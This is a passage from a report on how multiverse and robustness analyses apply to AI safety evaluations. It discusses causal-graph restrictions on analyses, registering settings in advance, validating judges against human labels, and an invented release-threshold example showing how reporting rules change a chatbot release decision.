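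The second design estimates the average well but each individual setting poorly, because a rate from 50 requests has a standard error of 5.7 points. Even if all twelve settings were equally strict, the highest and lowest measured rates would typically differ by about 18 points. To find the worst case, an evaluator has to run many more requests, at least on the settings that look worst in the first round. The International Network considers it an open question whether less resource-intensive versions of evaluations count as good practice.

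### Settings that answer another question

A long list of settings can also make a solid finding look fragile. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) shows how this happens in research on whether union members earn more. Researchers disagree about whether to compare workers within the same occupation. If occupation affects both union membership and wages, they should. But if joining a union helps workers move into better-paid occupations, comparing within occupations removes part of the effect they want to measure.

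Okubo drew each set of assumptions as a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, and ran only the analyses that were valid under that graph. With all the analyses pooled, one in five estimates was negative, and the average estimate was only 1.05 times its total standard error, below the conventional threshold of 2. Yet under each of the six graphs that allowed an estimate, union members earned significantly more. Pooling had made a disagreement about causes look like a fragile result. A seventh graph allowed no valid estimate from the data, so the conclusion holds only if one of the other six is right.

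Some claims remain poorly supported even with this kind of restriction. When Okubo applied it to the hurricane names, the effect was weak under every graph and rarely significant.

People can disagree about which settings are defensible. Okubo describes a dispute over a political science multiverse with 3.6 billion estimates. Katrin Auspurg argued that many of the analyses were unjustified, and in one application only 1,152 of 92,160 analyses passed her rules. The original authors replied that "what counts as justified is itself heavily contested". Okubo thinks both sides are partly right, and suggests that researchers state their rival assumptions and report the results under each.

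The principle behind these causal graphs applies to prompt templates, although the graphs themselves do not apply directly. Saraceno and Calcagnì's method requires all settings to target the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. Evaluators should therefore run a separate multiverse for each estimand. They should not average multiple-choice and free-text scores for sycophancy, because the formats seem to test different behaviour, but they can usually average scores from two paraphrases of the same instruction.

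### Choosing the list beforehand

The choice of which settings to include can change the result, so Linde and colleagues recommend registering the list before the analysis. *SafetyRepro* fixed the settings, the permitted combinations and the definition of the metric in advance, but discloses that it chose the pass marks and the comparisons to highlight after seeing the results.

Registration cannot stop a developer from trying settings privately and then registering the favourable ones. An outside evaluator could make this harder by drawing settings at random from a public list after the developer has submitted the model. Both sides would still need to trust the list's owner.

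Registered and stable results can still be wrong. A judge that labels every reply harmless will give the same verdict across all seeds, wordings and formats. Van der Ben and colleagues say that passing their check is "not a guarantee of validity". The International Network advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, which would expose such a judge.

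### A release threshold under three rules

Whether a model is released can depend on the reporting rule, as in this invented example. A developer has promised to release a chatbot only if fewer than 5% of its replies to harmful requests are harmful. The evaluator tests it on 1,000 requests, using every combination of three sets of judge instructions, two answer formats (an ordinary chat reply and a form) and three seeds. Each of the 18 runs generates new replies to the same requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies.

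| Judge instructions | Answer format | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chat | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| B | Chat | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| C | Chat | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| A | Form | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| B | Form | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| C | Form | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 7.4 |

Each rule leads to a different report and a different decision.

| Rule | Published result | Decision |
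|---|---|---|
| Single number | 3.4% harmful | Release |
| Average with interval | 4.7% harmful, 95% interval 3.4% to 6.0% | Test further |
| Worst defensible case | 7.4% harmful, with instructions C and the form | Do not release |

Under the single-number rule, the developer publishes only the first run, so readers cannot tell that 6 of the 18 runs were over the limit. A developer who happened to start with instructions C would have had to hold back the same model.

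The average of 4.7% is below the 5% limit, but the model passes only if the whole interval is below it too. The interval's width depends on which sources of uncertainty the evaluator includes. If only the seeds varied, the interval would be 4.6% to 4.8%, and the model would pass. The published interval accounts for the choice of requests, which has a standard error of up to 0.67 points. The evaluator would need about 19,000 requests to bring the upper end of that interval below 5% at the same average.

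The interval would be much wider still if it had to cover other reasonable judge instructions. The averages for A, B and C are 4.2%, 3.6% and 6.3%, which give an interval of about 1.2% to 8.2%. Testing more sets of instructions would narrow this interval, but adding requests would not narrow it much. Statistical models like those NIST applied to 22 language models can separate variation between test items from variation between runs, but they cannot account for judge instructions that nobody tested.

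The worst-case rule uses the average over seeds, 7.4%, rather than the highest single run, 7.7%. Seeds only add noise here, so taking their maximum would penalise an evaluator for running more of them. Testing more settings carries the same penalty, because an extra setting can raise the maximum but never lower it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which settings count as defensible. If the chatbot will never fill in forms, the worst case falls to 5.2%, which is still too high. If human reviewers find that instructions C wrongly flag harmless replies, it falls to 4.8%, and the model passes.

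A better rule is to treat each kind of setting according to its role. Users can choose the answer format, and a malicious user will choose whichever one works, so the worst format is the relevant one. The judge's instructions are part of the measuring instrument and users do not choose them, so the evaluator should check them against human labels and, if no version proves better than the others, average over them. Averaging over seeds and instructions gives 3.9% for chat replies and 5.5% for forms. Given these figures, the developer should not release the model with forms enabled, and should test more requests before releasing it for chat alone.
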